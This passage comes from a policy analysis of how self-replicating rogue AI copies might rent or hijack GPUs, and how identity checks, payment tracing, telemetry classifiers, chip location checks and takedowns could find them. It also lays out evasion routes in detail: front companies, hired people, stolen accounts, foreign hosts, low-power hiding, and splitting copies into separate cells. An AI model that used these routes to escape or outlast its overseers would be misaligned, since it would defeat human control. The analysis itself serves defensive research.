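| One server, no helper | Far too small | Host must identify a foreign customer and look into a claim to be American | No effect | AI needs somebody's identity |
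| Front company | Too small unless it rents hundreds of GPUs at one host | Host looks for the owners if the company is foreign | Matters only for large rentals with a parent in a listed country | Passes if a real person stands behind it |
| Hired human | Too small | Passes, and is exempt if in the US | No effect | Passes |
| Stolen account | Adds to the real customer's total | Real customer has already passed | No effect | Real customer has already passed |
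| Foreign host | Outside the scheme unless other countries join | Covered if it resells a US company's service | May lose chip supplies, but only over customers from listed countries | Depends on the host's own country |

Front companies have troubled banks for decades. Egan and Heim report that the US Treasury's financial-crime agency had difficulty enforcing its rules because shell companies hid their real owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a new rule requiring companies to register those owners, starting in January 2024, would reduce the problem. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud company can still ask a customer for its owners' names, but it has no complete government register to check them against.

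A person the AI hired to rent servers would pass the identity check, but their name would then be on record. Some people who would rent a server for a stranger anonymously might refuse if the police could trace the rental to them. Others would accept for more money, or because they believed the stranger's explanation.

Identity checks don't stop someone using a stolen account, because the real customer has already passed them. The host would have to notice a change in behaviour, such as a shop that had only ever rented web servers suddenly ordering GPUs. Egan and Heim's scheme includes watching for use that doesn't fit a customer's stated purpose, and the 2024 draft would have hosts log where each customer connects from. Either measure could flag a thief, but it could also flag an honest customer who has started a new project or moved to a new office.

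### Checking everyone who rents a GPU

Hosts could close the gap for small rentals by checking every GPU customer before the first hour of use. Many already ask for a card or phone number, so this would mostly affect the small hosts and marketplaces where a prepaid balance is enough to rent a GPU.

The price of a check matters most for small customers. If a document check costs $2, it adds almost nothing to the $720 or more that an A100 costs for a month, but a student who wants an RTX 3090 for one hour at 17 cents would pay about 12 times the rent for the check. The total could also grow large, judging by banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expected their own scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a few big customers, which would not be true of universal checks.

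The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Hosts would hold identity documents for everyone who rents a GPU, and thieves could steal those documents. A journalist analysing leaked files, or a dissident whose government can demand records from the host, might have good reasons to rent anonymously.

Hosts would also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a million accounts rent GPUs, ten of them belong to rogue AIs, and the check wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. Hosts would then have to investigate about 10,000 honest customers to find at most ten rogue AIs. Most of the honest customers could probably clear their names with another document, but someone would have to review each one.

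Checks would make a large deployment much harder than a small one. If each check stopped half of all false applications, an AI would need an average of two attempts to get one server and 200 to get a hundred. The hundred failures would be a strong warning only if hosts told each other about them. US competition law may restrict what rival companies can share. Egan and Heim wanted the government to publish guidance on this, and noted that the authorities had already accepted sharing information about cyber threats.

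The records would also help after somebody had found one copy of the AI. Investigators could search other hosts' records for the same wallet, internet address or company director, and perhaps find more copies. Identity checks could therefore be useful even if some rogue AIs got past them, provided the AI had reused an identifying detail. One stated purpose of the 2024 draft was to give law enforcement access to records.

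Know-your-customer checks work only if hosts carry them out. Egan and Heim write that US banks largely ignored a reporting law for more than a decade after 1972, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. The 2024 draft had heavier penalties. A violation could bring a fine of $250,000 or more, and a wilful one up to 20 years in prison. But a small host that loses an anonymous customer loses income immediately, while the chance of a penalty may seem remote.

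### Checks on payments

Governments could instead require hosts to accept money only from accounts whose owners have been identified. Card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges already check identities, so hosts would not have to collect documents themselves. An AI that earned cryptocurrency in its own wallet could not then spend it directly on servers. It would have to go through an exchange that asks for identification, or find somebody to pay on its behalf.

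In the EU and some other places, companies that transfer cryptocurrency for customers must pass on the names of the payer and the recipient. But a payment from a customer's private wallet straight to a host's private wallet may not go through any such company. A know-your-customer duty on the host would cover those payments too.

Such a rule would also cover far more than GPUs. It would require an identified payer for the small server that Roland Bewick's agent rented with bitcoin, and perhaps for the purchases, averaging 30 cents, that agents make with the x402 payment standard. An identity check on each of those purchases would cost more than the goods. It would be cheaper for a payment company to check an agent's owner once and vouch for the agent at many shops. But that company could then see much of what the owner buys. People without a bank account or accepted documents would lose access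 to hosting.

### Identifiers for agents

A host that sells to AI agents needs a way to tell who is responsible for them, and digital certificates could provide one. A person or company would register an agent with an issuer, which would check the registrant's identity and sign a certificate for the agent. The agent would attach the certificate to its orders and sign each order with a private key. The host would check both signatures and look up whether the issuer had cancelled the certificate. If an agent caused harm, the host would know whom to contact, and the issuer could cancel the certificate to shut the agent out of every host that checked.

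The certificate has to be traceable to a person or organisation. Conway's public directory of agents would not be enough, because its entries don't have to name the people behind the agents. The developer of a closed model could perhaps issue certificates for the agents that run on it. With an open-weight model, only the person running the agent could take responsibility.

A rogue AI could avoid presenting a certificate by posing as a human customer, so identifiers would keep it out only if hosts also checked people's identities. But identifiers would make those checks less burdensome, because honest agents could keep buying things without their owners having to show documents each time.

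An agent that goes rogue while working for an honest user would already have a valid certificate. The certificate could limit what the agent may buy, for example to $50 of services a month and no GPUs. The host could then refuse an order for a GPU server without judging the agent's intentions. Users who want their agents to rent GPUs would probably turn the limit off.

Certificates also raise a privacy problem. If an agent shows the same one everywhere, companies can compile a record of everything its owner has it do. If it shows each host a different one, the hosts can't tell that a hundred orders came from one agent unless the issuer helps them.

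### Resellers and hosts abroad

Identity checks at a large cloud company achieve little if a reseller will rent out the same machines to anyone. Under the 2024 draft, American cloud companies would have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. A cloud company that learned a reseller had not fixed a failure in its checks would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. American resellers could have shared their supplier's checking system. These rules would work for a reseller that depends on one large company, but would do little about a marketplace where thousands of people rent out their own gaming PCs, because no cloud company supplies those machines.

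A law on American cloud companies doesn't reach foreign hosts that own their hardware, but most of those hosts need American chips. Under the November 2026 rule, a host that doesn't know its customers may find it hard to buy more chips. BIS could in principle extend the requirement from customers in 22 countries to all customers. ABP Live reports that Nvidia already refuses to sell to companies that rent out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. Neither measure could do much about a host that didn't want more chips.

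Past controls have moved business abroad. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented the chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them. After India's 2022 order, several large VPN companies removed their servers from the country and served Indian customers from abroad.

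Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who cared about privacy would move to countries with weaker rules, and American cloud companies would lose business. They proposed an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering, which publishes a list of countries with poor controls so that banks elsewhere take extra care. Such a body could make large anonymous rentals rare, but a rogue AI that needed only one server with eight H100s would only have to find one host, in any country, that did not check its customers' identities.

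## Could monitoring reveal a hidden AI?

A hosting company that never asks for a customer's name can still watch what the customer's machines do. It has a fair chance of noticing an AI that attacks other computers or mines cryptocurrency, because few honest customers do either. An AI that only runs a model on a rented GPU is much harder to find, since many honest customers rent GPUs for that purpose.

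### Who can see what

Several parties see some trace of a running AI, but most of the traces have an ordinary explanation:

| Observer | What a hidden AI would look like | Lawful uses that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | GPU memory nearly full for weeks, uneven chip use, little traffic | A company's chatbot or coding agent |
| Owner of a hijacked machine | Extra load, a higher bill, an unfamiliar program | A colleague's experiment |
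| Network operator | One large download, then many short encrypted connections | Anyone running an agent on an open-weight model |
| Blockchain analyst | Irregular income and regular payments to a host | A freelancer or an authorised agent |
| Chip maker | A GPU's location, if the operator reports it | Any GPU that is where it should be |

Cloud hosts know the most about rented machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six of them and examined what hosts record. All of them have customer details and billing data, including which chips a customer used and for how long. They also measure power use and the traffic between servers, and some record how busy each GPU's processing units and memory are. They normally don't inspect customers' code or data. A customer can change a program's pattern of power use, usually with some loss of speed, but can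 hardly falsify the hours on the bill.

In these records, a single agent would produce an irregular pattern. The GPU's memory fills when the weights load and then stays nearly full. While the model reads a long input, the GPU does a lot of arithmetic and draws more power. While the model writes, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory, and while the harness waits for a web page or a command, the GPU does almost nothing. A software company's coding agent, left running overnight, would produce the same pattern. A thousand agents on a hundred servers would use the GPUs more steadily, as a popular chatbot does.

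Knowing which model is running would not reveal a rogue AI either, because a shop's chatbot and a rogue agent could both use Qwen3.6-27B. They would differ in their instructions, which are text in the machine's memory. Heim and colleagues considered whether hosts could cut off a particular dangerous model wherever it ran, such as an AI that spreads like a computer worm. They concluded that this was impossible in 2024 without looking at customers' code or data, although better technology might change that.

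An internet provider can see which addresses connect, when, and how much data they exchange, but encryption hides the content. Setting up a new copy of the 27-billion-parameter model at 8 bits means transferring 27 GB. That is easy to notice, but every lawful user of the model has to download it too. After that, an agent exchanges mostly text. If its model and harness run on different machines, the provider may be able to recognise the traffic between them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that the size and timing of a chatbot's encrypted messages can reveal the topic of a conversation. If the model and harness are on the same machine, this traffic doesn't cross the network.

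### Telling training from inference

Most research on recognising what a GPU is doing comes from people who want to enforce limits on training large models. They test whether an inspector could tell training from permitted work such as inference.

Training and inference make different physical demands on a chip. In inference, the chip passes text forward through the model's layers. In training, it does this and then works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, before updating the parameters. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for signs of this difference in nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. A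 classifier, a program that learned to sort the runs using these readings, separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

The readings reach the inspector through software on the machine, so anyone with full control of the machine could forge them, and an AI that had hijacked a server might have such control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work or an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into these three groups with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise because the chip draws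 less power during them.

A probe of this kind is harder to deceive, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. It may also reveal more than the inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover models' weights and reconstruct users' text. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) tries to do without trusted readings by measuring how calculation times and memory delays change when a GPU is busy. This can show that the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for.

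Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, disguised training as other work. Some disguises worked at first, but classifiers trained on other disguises recognised most of the new ones.

None of these tests tried to distinguish a rogue agent's inference from anyone else's, and even a perfect classifier would put both in the same group. It could reveal a rogue AI retraining itself, but one server can retrain a small model in about 14 hours, and many honest customers also retrain models.

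Accuracy would probably also be lower in a real data centre. Heim and colleagues describe earlier classifiers that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, but warn that the researchers mostly ran the programs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. They add that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a host that has to report suspicious customers to a regulator. The newer studies have some of the same weaknesses. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one GPU, with models of up to 21 billion parameters running in a continuous loop, whereas an agent keeps stopping to wait for its tools.

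### Ninety hidden AIs and ten thousand false alarms

Monitoring has the same problem with false alarms as identity checks. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that hidden AIs account for 100 out of 1,000,000 GPU rentals. Suppose also that a host has a test that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other rentals. No such test exists, but it would produce:

- correct alarms: 100 × 90% = 90
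- false alarms: 999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. If an employee could check each alarm in half an hour, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work, which a large cloud company could afford. It would be harder to decide what the employee should check, because most of the flagged customers would say they were running an agent, and so would a person who had rented the machine for a rogue AI.

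For half of the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about one honest rental in 11,000. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about one in 33 on an easier task. About 62% of the runs in their collection were also training runs. If only 1% of a host's rentals were training, about three in four alarms from a classifier with the same error rates would be false.

If the host ran a second, equally good test on only the flagged rentals, 81 hidden AIs and about 100 honest customers would remain flagged. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. But power use and chip use both depend on the same work, so an honest customer with an unusual program might well fail both tests. It would be more useful to combine signals from different sources, such as an odd pattern of chip use and a complaint from a company attacked from that machine.

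Hosts could also start by checking their largest customers, as Heim and colleagues suggest for finding big training runs. That would greatly reduce false alarms and might find a rogue AI running a thousand agents at one host, but it would miss an AI running on a single A100.

### Following the payments

Blockchain analysts try to work out which people and companies control the addresses in the public record of payments. If one bitcoin payment draws on several addresses, the same holder probably has the keys to all of them, so analysts treat them as one wallet. They can identify a company's addresses by buying something from it and seeing where the money goes.

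Searching all wallets for a rogue AI would have the same problem as searching all GPU rentals. A freelancer could also have small, irregular income and make a monthly payment to a hosting provider, and many authorised agents now make their own payments.

Tracing works better when investigators already have an address to start from, perhaps because the AI stole from someone or because they found its wallet on a seized machine. If the AI paid its host directly, they could follow the trail to a server:

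1. The blockchain shows a payment from the AI's wallet to an address that belongs to the host.
2. The host looks up the invoice for that payment.
3. The invoice leads to an account, and the account to the machines it rents.

Investigators need the host to have kept records and to search them, either voluntarily or under a court order. If the AI paid a reseller, they also need the reseller's records. The payment trail may also have gaps. Payments over Lightning, which Roland Bewick's agent used to rent its server, mostly do not appear on the public blockchain, and some cryptocurrencies hide the amounts and addresses.

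Past thefts show that investigators can trace much stolen cryptocurrency, though they may recover little of it. After thieves took about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, US investigators followed the coins for more than five years before they seized about 94,000 of them and arrested two people. The FBI linked the Bybit theft to North Korea within days. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that about 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% was not, and less than 4% had been frozen. A traceable payment could reveal a rogue AI's server even if nobody recovered the money.

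### Where the chips are

A chip registry would list individual AI chips with their owners and locations, and owners would have to report sales and moves. Location checks could then show whether a chip was at its registered location. Both ideas come mainly from efforts to stop chip smuggling to China.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses the delay in a chip's reply:

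1. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur queries a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. That would be enough to rule out mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

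Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings such as power, temperature and chip use to Nvidia's cloud service (Nvidia, 2026). The service can also estimate where the chips are, about as precisely as other internet services can, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. That may identify a country or a city, but probably not a building. The software cannot switch a GPU off, as Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

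Nvidia presented the service as optional in December 2025 but changed its policy in November 2026, while Congress was investigating whether its chips had reached China. At first Nvidia reportedly required the service only of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* added that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the service of all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the service then covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is probably around 1% of the AI chips in use or less. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas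 now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalty for non-compliance.

The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters equip advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final defence bill with few changes. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

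Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The committee's version does not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic auditor visits could be enough if the Department of Commerce chose that option. She argues that inspections should be random, because owners who know when to expect an auditor can move things beforehand. The replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest this danger is real. A June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the department up to a year after the Act became law to impose the requirement. A version of the bill summarised by PolicyRisk would also let the department record each covered chip's location and user, in effect creating a registry of exported chips.

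All of this would miss most of the machines that a rogue AI might use:

- **Gaming cards.** Fleet Intelligence is for data-centre chips. An earlier text of the Act from the House China Select Committee covers chips in certain export-control classes, which leave out most gaming cards. The RTX 3090 is well below the limit.
- **Older chips.** Fleet Intelligence works on the H100 and later generations, according to Nvidia, so it leaves out the A100. The service can check cryptographically that a GPU is genuine only on the two newest generations, although the H100 can also prove its identity this way, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. The Act would apply to chips that someone exports, or transfers abroad, after the requirement takes effect, so it would not reach the millions already installed.
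- **Chips in the United States.** The Act concerns exports, so a front company that bought a server in Texas and kept it there would not come under it.
- **Hijacked and rented servers.** These stay where their owners put them, and every location check would come back normal.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) discusses Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and likewise notes that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Location checks could help with a stolen server, because the owner would know it was in the wrong place. They could also make it harder for a rogue AI to assemble thousands of new chips in secret.

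### How intruders get caught

Monitoring does catch intruders, but often because of what they do to other machines. Alibaba Cloud's firewall, for example, detected the traffic from ROME before the team training it did. Honest customers rarely scan networks, guess passwords or contact known mining servers, so an alarm about one of these is much more likely to be correct than an alarm about inference.

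Cryptojacking is especially easy to act on. Google offers cloud customers a service that scans their virtual machines' memory for known mining programs. Many hosts forbid or restrict mining, so finding a miner gives them a reason to stop it. A host could use similar methods to find inference servers, but most of the servers it found would belong to customers who were allowed to run them.

An alarm also has to reach someone who acts on it, unlike the network-scanning alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed in June 2026.

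There is little public data on how long cryptocurrency miners go undetected in clouds. For intrusions of all kinds, Mandiant reported a median of 11 days before detection in 2024. The median was 10 days when organisations found the intruder themselves and 26 when an outsider told them. Some intruders stay much longer, such as the suspected Chinese spies who remained in some research networks for more than a year. The statistics leave out intruders who were never found, so the true times are probably longer.

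On a hijacked machine, an AI that used little computing power would be less likely to attract attention. For a company whose $50,000 monthly cloud bill normally varies by 10%, an extra A100 would add about 2%, which could easily go unnoticed, while an extra server with eight H100s would add about 34%. If the AI used an idle GPU that the company already owned, the only extra cost would be electricity, at most about $46 a month for an A100. Cryptojackers already keep their processor use low to avoid detection, as the security firm RedLock found in Tesla's cloud account in 2018.

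Low power use would matter less on a rented machine, because the host expects customers to use what they pay for. Using little power would also reduce how much work the AI could do. A copy that was active for two hours a day would do a twelfth of the work of one that never stopped.

The owner of a hijacked machine has an advantage over a cloud host, because the owner can find out what is supposed to be running there. If the machine is meant to run a company's database, an inference server on it is suspicious however little power it uses. An intruder with administrator control might hide the program from the machine's own tools, but the owner could still find the many-gigabyte file of model weights by inspecting the disk from another computer.

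## Could scattered copies be shut down, or would they grow?

A few scattered copies of a rogue AI could plausibly survive for a long time, even if governments tried hard to remove them. They are much less likely to gain a large share of the world's computing power, because copies that spend more money and do more work leave more traces. How far the AI spread would depend on how fast its copies set up new ones and how fast people removed them.

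### Founding and removal

Qu and colleagues use the word "lineage" for copies that descend from one another. They argue that a lineage can outlast the loss of any one copy if:

rate of founding new copies > rate of takedown

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each copy founds another every 10 days and lasts 14 days on average. A hundred copies then gain 10 a day and lose about 7, and the population doubles in about 24 days:

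0.693 ÷ (1/10 − 1/14) ≈ 24 days

If copies last only 7 days on average, every hundred copies lose about 14 a day and add about 10, so the population halves in about 16 days. The population holds steady if copies last 10 days on average.

Nobody has measured either rate for a rogue AI, but a 14-day lifetime is not absurd for a copy on hijacked servers. Air and colleagues quoted a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. If the chance of detection is the same each day, a median of ten days means an average of about 14. That median covers intrusions of all kinds, though, and an owner who detects an intruder may need more time to remove it. A copy that rents its servers, pays its bills and attacks nobody might last for many months.

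The founding rate is harder to guess. In the Palisade chain, each new machine took less than an hour, but the researchers had supplied the targets. A copy that rents its machines also needs savings. If hosts want a month's rent in advance, a copy that founds another on an A100 every ten days must pay $1,080 each time, three times what its own server costs over those ten days. An agent that only covers its own costs can't found any copies this way.

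A lineage can die out by chance even when copies are founded faster than they are removed. With a 14-day lifetime, a copy founds 1.4 others on average, but about 42% of copies disappear before founding any. If the rates stay constant and removals are independent, a lineage that starts with one copy has a 71% chance of eventually dying out, compared with 19% for five copies and about 3% for ten. Removing copies early is therefore especially valuable, and a person who released ten copies at once would give the AI a much better start than a single escape.

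The rates would also change. Founding would probably slow as the copies used up the most vulnerable servers and the least careful hosts. Qu and colleagues describe a future agent that could respond by tracking its profits and bans, testing changes to its methods and undoing those that failed. But they add that current agents tend to build on their own early mistakes during long jobs, and that attempts at self-improvement can break working abilities. If an agent copied itself after a bad change, its copies would have the same fault.

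### One clue, many copies

The calculation so far assumes that finding one copy does not help investigators find others. But related copies may share a wallet, a host, a supplier of model access or an unusual file of retrained weights. An investigator who identifies one of these can search for other copies that use it.

Suppose the population doubles every 24 days and investigators make one such discovery every 60 days. The population grows about 5.5-fold between discoveries, so each discovery must remove more than 82% of the copies to stop the growth. Removing half sets the population back by only 24 days. Mass removals must therefore be very thorough or very frequent, unless hosts also get faster at removing individual copies.

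The AI could protect itself by dividing its copies into, say, 20 unconnected groups of equal size, so that the discovery of one group removes only 5% of the copies. But each group would have to earn its own money and find its own hosts, and could not warn or rescue the others. The groups might also be less independent than they seem, because groups that run the same model with the same instructions may well choose the same hosts and make the same mistakes.

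### The dispute over eradication

In the 2024 debate under Segerie's post, AI researchers disagreed about how much this matters. Richard Ngo, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, argued that rogue AIs would have to operate at the fringes of society and constantly fight attempts to find them. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, he added, they would also have to fool the police. He thought a superintelligence could do this, but he considered the danger overrated for AIs of roughly human ability.

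Hjalmar Wijk, who later co-wrote METR's post on rogue replication, replied that shutting down every rogue AI might be quite hard. He imagined dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each with enough labour to organise security in its own way. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even with great effort, and Wijk expected similar trouble with rogue AIs. But he thought the world could keep them away from most GPUs, and he did not argue that survival alone would let them take over or do great damage.

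Wijk was answering Ngo's earlier point that the more labour the AIs have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of leaving a serious clue. Ten copies would leave one about every 100 days, and a thousand copies would leave one a day on average. If a clue exposes the whole lineage, Ngo is right that growth makes the AIs easier to shut down. But if it exposes only one cell, the lineage can lose a cell every day and still grow, provided the other cells replace it fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether an AI could keep its cells separate as it grew.

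Scattered copies of an AI would be easier to eliminate than insurgents or hackers in some ways and harder in others. Many of these groups last because they have sympathisers or a safe territory, which an AI would usually lack. Investigators who seized an unencrypted copy could also run it thousands of times to learn how it chooses hosts, which they can't do with a captured insurgent. But one surviving copy could rebuild the whole population if it had money and found machines, while a human group needs years to recruit and train new members.

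Ngo also thought it would be relatively easy to stop rogue AIs from paying for compute, but Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted it. The evidence on identity checks supports Greenblatt if the AI rents a single server, but Ngo if it rents a hundred from one host.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie questioned whether governments would try to shut down scattered copies. Rules that hamper rogue agents would also hamper useful ones, so he expected some rogue AIs to provoke no serious response. In his view, an AI that hid on laptops and had human helpers could become a permanent nuisance, like an endemic virus. Most laptops can run only small models, and slowly, so such an AI would probably be weak at first. It could get stronger without doing any research, though, because people keep publishing better small models.

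### Would lawful operators stay ahead?

Ngo expected rogue AIs to stay marginal mainly because of competition. To remain important, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies do, with far less computing power.

If a lineage started with ten copies on one GPU each and doubled every 24 days, it would have a thousand copies after about five months and pay about $1.1 million a month in rent. After about 14 months it would have 1.7 million GPUs, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The rent would be about $1.8 billion a month, even if all the lineage's GPUs were A100s. It could hardly keep growing at that rate for so long, because it would run out of willing hosts, customers or victims, and every large cloud company would be looking for it.

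Another commenter in the debate pointed out that lawful companies can run the same kind of agent, rent more servers with the profits and have the agents set them up. Competition from these companies would lower the price of AI work, or raise the price of compute, until little profit was left for anyone. A rogue AI that relied on honest work would then have no surplus to start new copies. To grow, it would have to steal or be unusually good at something customers would pay for.

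Donald Hobson, another participant, objected that rogue AIs might have more compute than the companies if only the companies obeyed the law. He suggested that a good enough hacker could take over more than 90% of the internet. But most devices on the internet can't run a useful model, and most AI chips are in a few companies' data centres. To overtake the companies, a rogue AI would have to seize a large part of those data centres and keep control of it even though the owners could cut the power.

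The lead of lawful operators could fail to protect anyone in several ways. Greenblatt worried most about a deliberate slowdown. If governments paused AI development because it had become dangerous, rogue AIs would not obey. They would also be harder to find than a company breaking the rules, because a company has human employees. Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily restrict rogue AIs. Greenblatt thought there was about a 60% chance that Ngo was right, which did not reassure him enough. He guessed that powerful rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

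A rogue AI could also steal a better model instead of developing one, as another commenter noted. One theft from a leading company might make up for years of slower research, but the AI would still need enough GPUs to run the stolen model.

The companies' own AIs might also be untrustworthy. Wijk agreed that rogue AIs would be unlikely to compete with companies that have many more GPUs, but only if there were no slowdowns, regulatory obstacles or problems with controlling AI. Ngo was more concerned about the millions of AIs that companies would deliberately deploy, some for sensitive work such as AI research. If those AIs cannot be trusted, the companies' larger supply of chips is no protection.

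Having more chips also doesn't by itself remove anyone else's copies. Greenblatt said he did not know whether attack or defence would have the advantage, and thought a full defence might require things organisations are unwilling to do. His example was releasing huge numbers of controlled AI agents that might commit crimes to take the opportunities rogue AIs would otherwise exploit.

### What happened after botnet takedowns

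Botnets offer the best evidence on removing programs from machines all over the world. Police and companies usually go after the control servers, which send orders to the hijacked devices, because there are far fewer servers than devices. For example, Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* traced 66,596 attack commands over four months to only 82 control servers.

In October 2020, Microsoft used a US court order against TrickBot, a botnet that had infected more than a million computers. Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 control servers they had identified. The operators then brought 59 new servers online, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of them. By 18 October, 120 of the 128 servers were disabled, but TrickBot kept operating until early 2022.

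In January 2021, police from eight countries took over hundreds of servers behind another botnet, Emotet. In April, they used those servers to delete the malware from infected computers, which most takedowns don't do. Emotet still returned that November, when its operators used computers controlled by TrickBot, which had survived its own takedown, to install it again.

Defenders have acted repeatedly against Kimwolf, a botnet of TV boxes, and its predecessor, Aisuru. Network companies cut off Aisuru's devices from known control servers, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. On 2 January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the flaw that had let Kimwolf spread quickly. Krebs on Security reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but that several other botnets then copied its method and competed for the same devices.

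On 19 March, US investigators carried out warrants to seize internet domains and virtual servers behind Kimwolf and three other botnets, Krebs on Security reports. Some of the virtual servers that controlled Kimwolf were hosted by a single cloud company, DigitalOcean, according to Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*. A shared supplier like this can expose a whole network. But a day later, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) described a new rival.

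Police also arrested an alleged operator, but Kimwolf's developers released a new version within months, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. The new version reads its orders from the Ethereum blockchain, where police can't seize them as they would a server.

Some botnets never come back, so these cases show what determined operators can do, not what usually happens. In all three cases, people outside the botnet rebuilt it. A rogue AI without human helpers would need a surviving copy that could do the rebuilding.

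Such takedowns would be less effective against copies that have their own weights and harness, because these don't need orders from a control server. Police would have to stop each one separately. If the copies instead all bought inference from one model provider, cutting off that supply would stop them all at once. A botnet that loses 100,000 devices such as TV boxes can easily infect others, but copies of a capable AI are harder to replace because each one needs a suitable GPU.

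### Last-resort measures

Vermeer (2025) considers a far more extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND. The AI in his scenario has spread around the world, can function without human maintainers and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three measures the United States might take quickly and alone, and finds none of them reliable.

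The most destructive option would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. A single explosion would produce a pulse of at least 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

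Even then, the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be shielded about as well. The pulse could badly damage power grids, which would hurt both the AI and the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer discusses three ways to do it:

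- **Routing.** The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the AI might find other routes.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If all of them stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on.
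- **Cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links, so some connections would remain.

A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, and it would not directly remove any running copies. In the earlier illustration, if a shutdown prevented any new copies and the removal rate stayed the same, a thousand copies would take about 97 days to fall to an average of one. Removal would probably slow down, however, because the people doing it also need the internet. Copies on rented computers might disappear sooner, because they could no longer earn money or pay the rent.

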